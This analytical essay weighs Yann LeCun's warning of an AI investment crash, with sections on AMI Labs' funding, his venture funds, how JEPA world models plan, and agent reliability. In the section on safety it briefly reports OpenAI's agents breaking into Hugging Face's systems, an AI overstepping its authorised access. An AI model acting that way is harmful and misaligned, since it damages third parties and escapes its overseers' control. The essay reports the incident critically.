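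The closest example of one lab's problems spreading to its backers and suppliers came on 4 December, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within a day in Tokyo, and CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, fell 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Shares in Oracle, another supplier, fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

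A separate report that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late helped push its shares down 8.1%, which makes that day's evidence harder to interpret. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The index closed at 7,297, which was 5.6% higher than on 20 November but at least 5% below its record.

The fall in AI shares is serious, but it isn't yet the crash LeCun described. It did not start with a failed funding round, and Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history during the market's worst week in more than 18 months. Only five of the past 15 corrections from record highs had turned into bear markets, according to Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade, but one in three is still a sizeable chance.

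### Warnings from economists, and the replies

In October 2025, eight months before LeCun spoke, the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that shares in AI companies looked especially expensive. The same month, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the AI boom might end like the dot-com boom of the 1990s, but he expected less harm to the financial system because companies were not funding the boom with debt.

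That reassurance is weaker now that several of the largest builders spend more cash than they generate. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that their borrowing could make credit more expensive for other businesses. He added, "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia." The declines in AI shares had not spread to the wider market by early December. On both 20 November and 4 December, most shares outside technology rose while AI shares fell, though the effects of tighter credit could take longer to appear.

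Others have warned about individual steps in this sequence. The research firm Gartner thinks much of the spending on data centres may never pay off. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that Anthropic's listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to Stan. A listing exposes ordinary savers to losses on a lab, but it also reduces the danger LeCun had in mind, because shareholders who lose confidence can't ask for their money back.

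Defenders of the spending reply that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and the high rent Anthropic pays SpaceX supports them. But labs pay for part of their computing with investors' money, so the shortage would shrink if that money disappeared. The defenders' argument is stronger for Anthropic, whose sales covered nearly all of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, than for OpenAI, which spends far more than its customers pay.

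Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, compared the current spending with the early years of the company's cloud business, when Amazon built for years before demand caught up. That business now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* objected that the first build-out cost a fraction as much. Amazon could have absorbed a failure then without much trouble for its lenders or suppliers, but a failure at today's scale could hurt them more.

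The wealth of the biggest spenders is a better reason for calm. Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, so even a $50 billion write-down would take little more than a third of one year's profit. CoreWeave and Nebius don't have profits large enough to absorb such a loss. And a company can survive a crash that ruins many of its shareholders. Amazon survived the end of the dot-com boom, but its shares lost more than 90% of their value.

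### What would be left after a crash

Optimists also point out that useful things can outlast a crash. British investors invested heavily in railways in the 1840s, but railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. The finished lines stayed open, and trains still run on many of them.

Fibre-optic cable had a similar history. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more of it than anyone needed at the time. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with assets of about $22 billion on its books. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million. The new owners could charge low prices and still make money because they had paid so little for the cables.

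AI data centres would leave less behind than fibre networks, which can carry traffic for decades and whose capacity engineers can increase by replacing the equipment at either end. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. In the $35 billion data centre example, $25 billion went on chips, so after five years the owner would have little more than the building and its power supply, which had cost $10 billion. Some software would also last, since anyone could keep using published models and cheaper ways of running them after the companies that developed them had failed.

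None of this refutes LeCun's warning. Customers of the railways and Global Crossing benefited from the lines and cables, but the original investors who paid for them lost money. If AI follows the same course, the crash he warns of will happen, even though the world will still get something useful from AI.

### How far the Uber comparison goes

Gizmodo's comparison with Uber is more relevant to LeCun's claim that investors can't pay "for a very long" time. Uber, founded in 2009, made its first full-year operating profit in 2023. It had about $29 billion in operating losses from 2016 to 2022, but it still found investors, listed on the stock market and eventually raised its fares enough to make money. A company can therefore lose large sums for more than a decade and still become profitable.

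OpenAI's losses are much larger than Uber's were. OpenAI lost more than $29 billion in the 18 months to June 2026, and it projects a shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Few investors can provide money on that scale, so losing one or two of them would matter more to OpenAI than it did to Uber.

Uber could also cut its costs more easily than an AI lab can. Its drivers supplied the cars and were paid mostly by the ride, so much of Uber's cost disappeared when people took fewer rides. A lab with a ten-year contract for computing owes the money no matter how many customers it has.

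Labs may also find it harder to raise prices than Uber did. When Uber raised its fares, riders in many cities had only one or two other apps, and taxis were scarcer than before. Programmers can switch between labs' models much more easily, and open-weight models would remain available even if several labs went bankrupt.

Gizmodo also cited SpaceX's rising share price in June as a sign that investors would fund almost anything, but the rise lasted only a few weeks. SpaceX could still borrow $32 billion in November, but at a much higher cost, so investors seem to be still willing to provide money but more selective. OpenAI's attempt to list in 2027 will show how selective they have become.

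## World models and LeCun's stake in the argument

LeCun's company might gain if investors stopped funding language models. AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised its money on the thesis that such models are a dead end, and The Decoder pointed out that a crash could send more money to the alternative. Because AMI already has its funding, it could also hire researchers and rent chips for less after a crash. But investors who have just lost money on one kind of AI may not want to fund another, which could make AMI's next funding round much harder.

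### AMI Labs and its investors

AMI announced on 10 March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. It was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Sacra's *AMI Labs* put its value after the investment at about $4.5 billion, so the new investors bought roughly 23% of the company. In December, AMI had been seeking €500 million (about $586 million), Fortune (2025) reported.

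Jones Day's *Advanced Machine Intelligence raises record $1.03 billion financing round* (2026), a notice from AMI's lawyers, lists five joint lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Sacra's longer list includes Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web.

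AMI's funding round is weak evidence that investors were coming to share LeCun's view, though Brown University (2026), where he spoke that spring, took it as a sign that they were. Nvidia earns far more from language models than it could lose on AMI, so its investment looks more like a cheap hedge. Anthropic's listing in November raised nearly 80 times as much as AMI had.

LeCun is AMI's executive chairman and still a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health technology company Nabla. Reports of the funding round did not include LeCun's shareholding, but at a $4.5 billion valuation, a 10% stake would be worth about $450 million.

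AMI does not seem to have raised money again by early December, but it probably will have to. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) described plans for health care, robotics and hardware design, such as improving aircraft components, with a general-purpose world model as the long-term goal. That is a lot of research to fund before earning much revenue, so LeCun still had a reason in June to keep investors interested.

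According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, AMI isn't trying to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, and LeCun has suggested Meta could be an early customer. It's fair to say that AMI isn't competing with the labs for customers for now, but it does compete with them for researchers and investors' money, the two things he talked about in June.

World models may have their own bubble. 张 (2026) reported in *世界是个什么模型？* that about 100 Chinese companies said they were working on world models and that the field had raised more than 10 billion yuan in the first half of the year. A partner at a leading venture capital firm thought that at most three to five start-ups were really pretraining such models, which costs around 100 million yuan a run. Others had changed little except the sector named in their pitch. One company in Suzhou turned users' photographs into 3D models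 in 2024, and by June 2026 it was presenting itself as a "spatial intelligence and world model" start-up.

张 traced the rush partly to AMI's own round and to the $1 billion that computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, raised around the same time. LeCun has worked on the subject for years, so the rush doesn't make AMI a fake, but it does mean that money leaving language models could go from one overpriced sector to another. 张 said commercial use of world models may be five to ten years away.

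### His two venture funds

On Friday 10 July, after the interview, a new venture capital firm called Extelligence Invest listed LeCun as one of two "non-managing" general partners. Within about eight hours, its website was down, LeCun had withdrawn and the fund had collapsed, according to *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* (Dina, 2026). The stated problem was undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds. Sifted, whose reporter had confirmed LeCun's involvement with his spokesperson before breaking the story, covered the affair in a podcast episode, *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund* (2026).

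Less than four weeks later, on 5 August, he joined 224 Ventures. His fellow partner, Oriol Vinyals, had been a technical leader of Google's Gemini models until that day. The firm had more than $100 million in assets. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the firm had raised about $30 million towards an $81 million fund for young companies and had put over $60 million into more mature AI companies. It invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in start-ups worth less than $100 million.

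This gives LeCun conflicting financial interests. The fund favors researchers who build models cheaply, and they would benefit if customers tired of expensive ones. It also backs companies that make AI applications. Many such companies pay to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so a sharp price rise would hurt them. The fund hasn't disclosed its investments, so outsiders can't tell which interest is larger.

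### How a JEPA predicts and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022 and developed at Meta. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a frame of video. A JEPA predicts embeddings, so it doesn't have to generate the next frame itself.

Training a JEPA to control a robot goes roughly like this:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding.
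2. A predictor takes that embedding and an action, and calculates what the next embedding should be.
3. The encoder turns the image recorded after the action into an embedding too.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to the outcome.

With x for the image, a for the action, E for the encoder and P for the predictor, the quantity to minimise (the loss) can be written:

- Loss = ‖P(E(x now), a) − E(x next)‖² + λR

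The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual embedding. The second prevents collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding. The predictor could then be right every time, but the embeddings would contain no information about the images. R is a penalty that grows when the embeddings bunch together, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead prevent collapse by comparing predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

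Suppose the encoder has learned to describe a robot's gripper with two numbers, its horizontal position and its height in centimetres. (Real embeddings have far more numbers, and few have such a plain meaning.) The gripper is at (10, 5), and the action is to move 4 cm to the right. The predictor outputs (14, 5), but the arm slips and the encoder maps the next image to (13, 5). The squared error is 1, and training adjusts the networks slightly to reduce it.

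A user gives the robot a picture of the goal, which the encoder places at (16, 9). To plan, the system then uses the predictor to test actions without moving the arm.

| Action considered | Predicted result | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left 4 cm | (6, 5) | 116 |
| Up 4 cm | (10, 9) | 36 |
| Right 4 cm | (14, 5) | 20 |
| Right 4 cm and up 4 cm | (14, 9) | 4 |

The robot carries out the last action, takes a new picture and searches again. If the embeddings had collapsed, every distance in the table would be zero, so the robot could not use the distances to choose a movement.

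A model that predicts embeddings doesn't have to predict details that are unpredictable. A system that generates video of a garden has to place every leaf in the wind, while a JEPA can leave the leaves out. But it may also leave out a small detail that matters, such as a loose screw, because the loss favors predictable features whether or not a later task will need them.

AMI's rejection of "generative approaches" does not imply a rejection of the Transformer, the type of network language models use, though SiliconANGLE linked the two. Meta's video JEPAs are also built from Transformers, but they differ from language models in what they learn to predict.

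LeCun also presents the design as safer. In an interview quoted by VentureBeat, he said that when people give these systems goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals." That holds only as far as the predictor is accurate and the goal is well chosen. The search can settle on an action that turns out badly even though its predicted result looked good.

Another difficulty is that LeCun's own later remarks imply an agent can stick to its goal and still do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, sticking to the goal can't be enough to make a JEPA safe.

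### What JEPAs have done so far

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025 with LeCun as a co-author. The team first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action data, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the summary reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the test required Franka robot arms in two laboratories to reach goals shown in images. The team had collected no training data from those robots in those rooms.

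The paper compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a robot controller that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. These are average success rates across the two laboratories, with about ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

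That is a big improvement on Octo, but a robot that drops one cup in five is still a long way from being useful in a home. It seems odd that the robot succeeded more often at placing the cup than at merely grasping it, but this is probably because the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages in the longer task. People had therefore done part of the planning, and the system looked only one movement ahead at a time. The team also had to position the camera carefully.

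LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, offers a simpler way to prevent collapse than the collection of tricks that earlier systems relied on. Balestriero and LeCun argued mathematically that embeddings serve unknown later tasks best when they spread out evenly in every direction, in the shape of a bell curve, and they wrote a penalty that enforces this, with one main setting to tune. They tried it on more than 60 network designs. A large one, with a simple classifier on top, sorted 79% of ImageNet photographs into the correct one of 1,000 categories. The gain is more in simplicity than in scores, since Meta's DINOv2 had already passed 86% in 2023, though after training on about 100 times as many images.

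In March 2026, *LeWorldModel*, by Lucas Maes and colleagues including LeCun, used the same kind of penalty to train an encoder and predictor together from raw images. The model has about 15 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and trains on a single chip in a few hours. It did about as well as larger world models on various simulated control tasks. V-JEPA 2.1, published the same month, raised real robots' success rate at grasping by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2.

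According to the subtitle of Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), a further batch of preprints from late May supported the theory behind the JEPA target, but current models were still brittle.

These results come largely from Meta and universities. SiliconANGLE reported that AMI promised in March to release its first models "quickly", publish papers and make some of its code public. Nine months later, the public evidence for its technology still comes mainly from work it doesn't own, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether the company has got any further.

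### Whether reliable agents need world models

LeCun doubts there will be "generalized reliable agentic systems" until they are based on world models, as TechSpot quoted him. His main reason is that an agent has to predict what its actions will do to choose between them. He says a language model only continues a text.

He has also argued since at least 2023 that a model's mistakes accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going irrecoverably wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time.

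The formula is correct, but labs can lower e, and an agent that notices its mistakes can recover from many of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

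An agent that fails half the time is unreliable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that an agent's chance of failure might be roughly constant for each hour of work, which is LeCun's formula with hours in place of steps. On that assumption, a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 4-hour tasks 90% of the time and tasks of about 24 minutes 99% of the time.

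For 99% reliability over an eight-hour day, the 27 hours would have to grow to about 550, which would take around 16 months at METR's rate. This is only an illustration, since the trend may slow and tasks without checkable answers could be much harder, but it shows that LeCun's formula sets no fixed limit.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) supports him better. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its staff. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings were important. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

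LeCun is right that nobody has a general and reliable agent yet, but that doesn't show that a world model is what's missing. Poor judgement about which finding matters is hard to trace to a weak grasp of physical cause and effect, and nobody has tested a JEPA on Epoch's tasks. Errors would compound in LeCun's approach too, because a long plan feeds each prediction into the next.

LeCun's argument is stronger for machines that work in the physical world. In July he told the RAISE Summit in Paris that language models were "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He saw this as the reason there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. A robot needs to predict the results of its actions more than a programming agent does, because the agent can run its code, read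 the error message and try again with almost no harm, while a robot that learns this way breaks things.

The robotics industry has moved somewhat toward his position. 张 reported that models that extend a language model to control a robot's movements were the main approach in 2024 and 2025 but ran into limits in 2026, after which nearly every Chinese robotics company adopted the term "world model". Companies were using the label so freely that its adoption is better evidence of what investors wanted to hear than of what works.

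According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun also claims that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the text used to train a large language model contains. His figure of roughly 115 trillion bytes assumes about 16,000 waking hours and 2 million bytes a second sent from the eyes to the brain.

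The comparison does suggest that text is a narrow source of information, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of what the eye sends is nearly identical to what it sent a moment before, and children born blind still learn to reason well. Leading labs also now train their models on images, so "language model" is a less accurate description than it used to be.

### World models inside language models

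Language models may already have world models, learned because they help predict text. In the classic experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it a board or the rules, yet they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's moves changed to match.

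In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a weakness in such models. They trained a model on taxi routes in New York, and its directions were almost always valid. But the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its directions often failed when the researchers forced it to make detours. Both experiments used small models made for the purpose, so they show what can happen, but not how good the internal models of Claude or GPT are.

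*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, bears directly on LeCun's claim. It proves that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, and that better agents need more accurate models. An observer could in principle recover the model from the agent's choices.

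LeCun's claim is therefore close to a theorem if "based on world models" means that a system contains a world model, but then it doesn't count against language models, which could acquire one in training. The claim does count against them if the phrase means that a system is built as a JEPA or something like it, but the proof doesn't support that version. LeCun needs the second meaning for his case against OpenAI and Anthropic. He also needs to say in advance what would prove him wrong, because otherwise he could credit any reliable language-model agent with a hidden world model and claim to have been right.

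World models and language models can also work together. Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system, with about 8 billion parameters, got leading results for its size at answering questions about videos. LeCun's favoured technology may become a component of the systems he criticises.

### Whether his approach would be cheaper

LeCun's complaint about running costs would be a strong selling point for AMI if its own systems were cheaper to run, and some evidence suggests they could be. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, choosing each robot movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model. *LeWorldModel* planned up to 48 times faster than world models that rely on large pretrained encoders.

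Both comparisons are with other world models. For language, the closest evidence is VL-JEPA, a system from late 2025 that answers questions about images and video by predicting the embedding of the answer and turning it into words only when needed. On one test of continuous video, this cut how often it produced text by a factor of about 2.85, with similar accuracy. This saving is useful but much smaller than those the labs have already made in a year or two by other means.

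Searching also takes computation. V-JEPA 2 evaluated 800 possible actions in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 predictions for a single small movement. This is practical because each prediction takes little computation. An agent planning a week of office work would face vastly more possibilities, and nobody has shown that a JEPA could do such a job or published what it would cost to run.

### Which claims depend on trusting LeCun

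LeCun's interest is large enough to matter, but The Next Web overstated it by calling him "the least disinterested person" to warn of a bubble. Altman and Musk have more money at stake.

LeCun's stake in the argument matters little for several of his claims, because anyone can check them. The founders' departures are on record, Grok's scores are public, and SpaceX and Anthropic have now published accounts. His statement that every lab was losing money turned out to be wrong about Anthropic that quarter.

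LeCun gave outsiders no way to check his claim that top researchers won't work for Musk. How long investors will keep paying and whether AI needs world models are also matters of judgement. On all three, readers have to weigh his experience against what he would gain by being believed.

LeCun's experience gives his argument some weight, and so does its timing. He was already arguing for JEPA and against relying on language models in 2022, when he worked for Meta. Meta was developing its own language models, so his views did not help its products. He later started AMI because of those views, so he is unlikely to have invented them to attract investors. In April he told an audience at Brown that the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence and that this was "complete BS". Having raised a billion dollars on that opinion, he may find it harder to soften or give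 up.

LeCun readily sees this problem in others. In Forlini's interview, published on 1 October, he said that people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. He also called Amodei "deluded" and said that warnings of extinction were terrible marketing for the industry.
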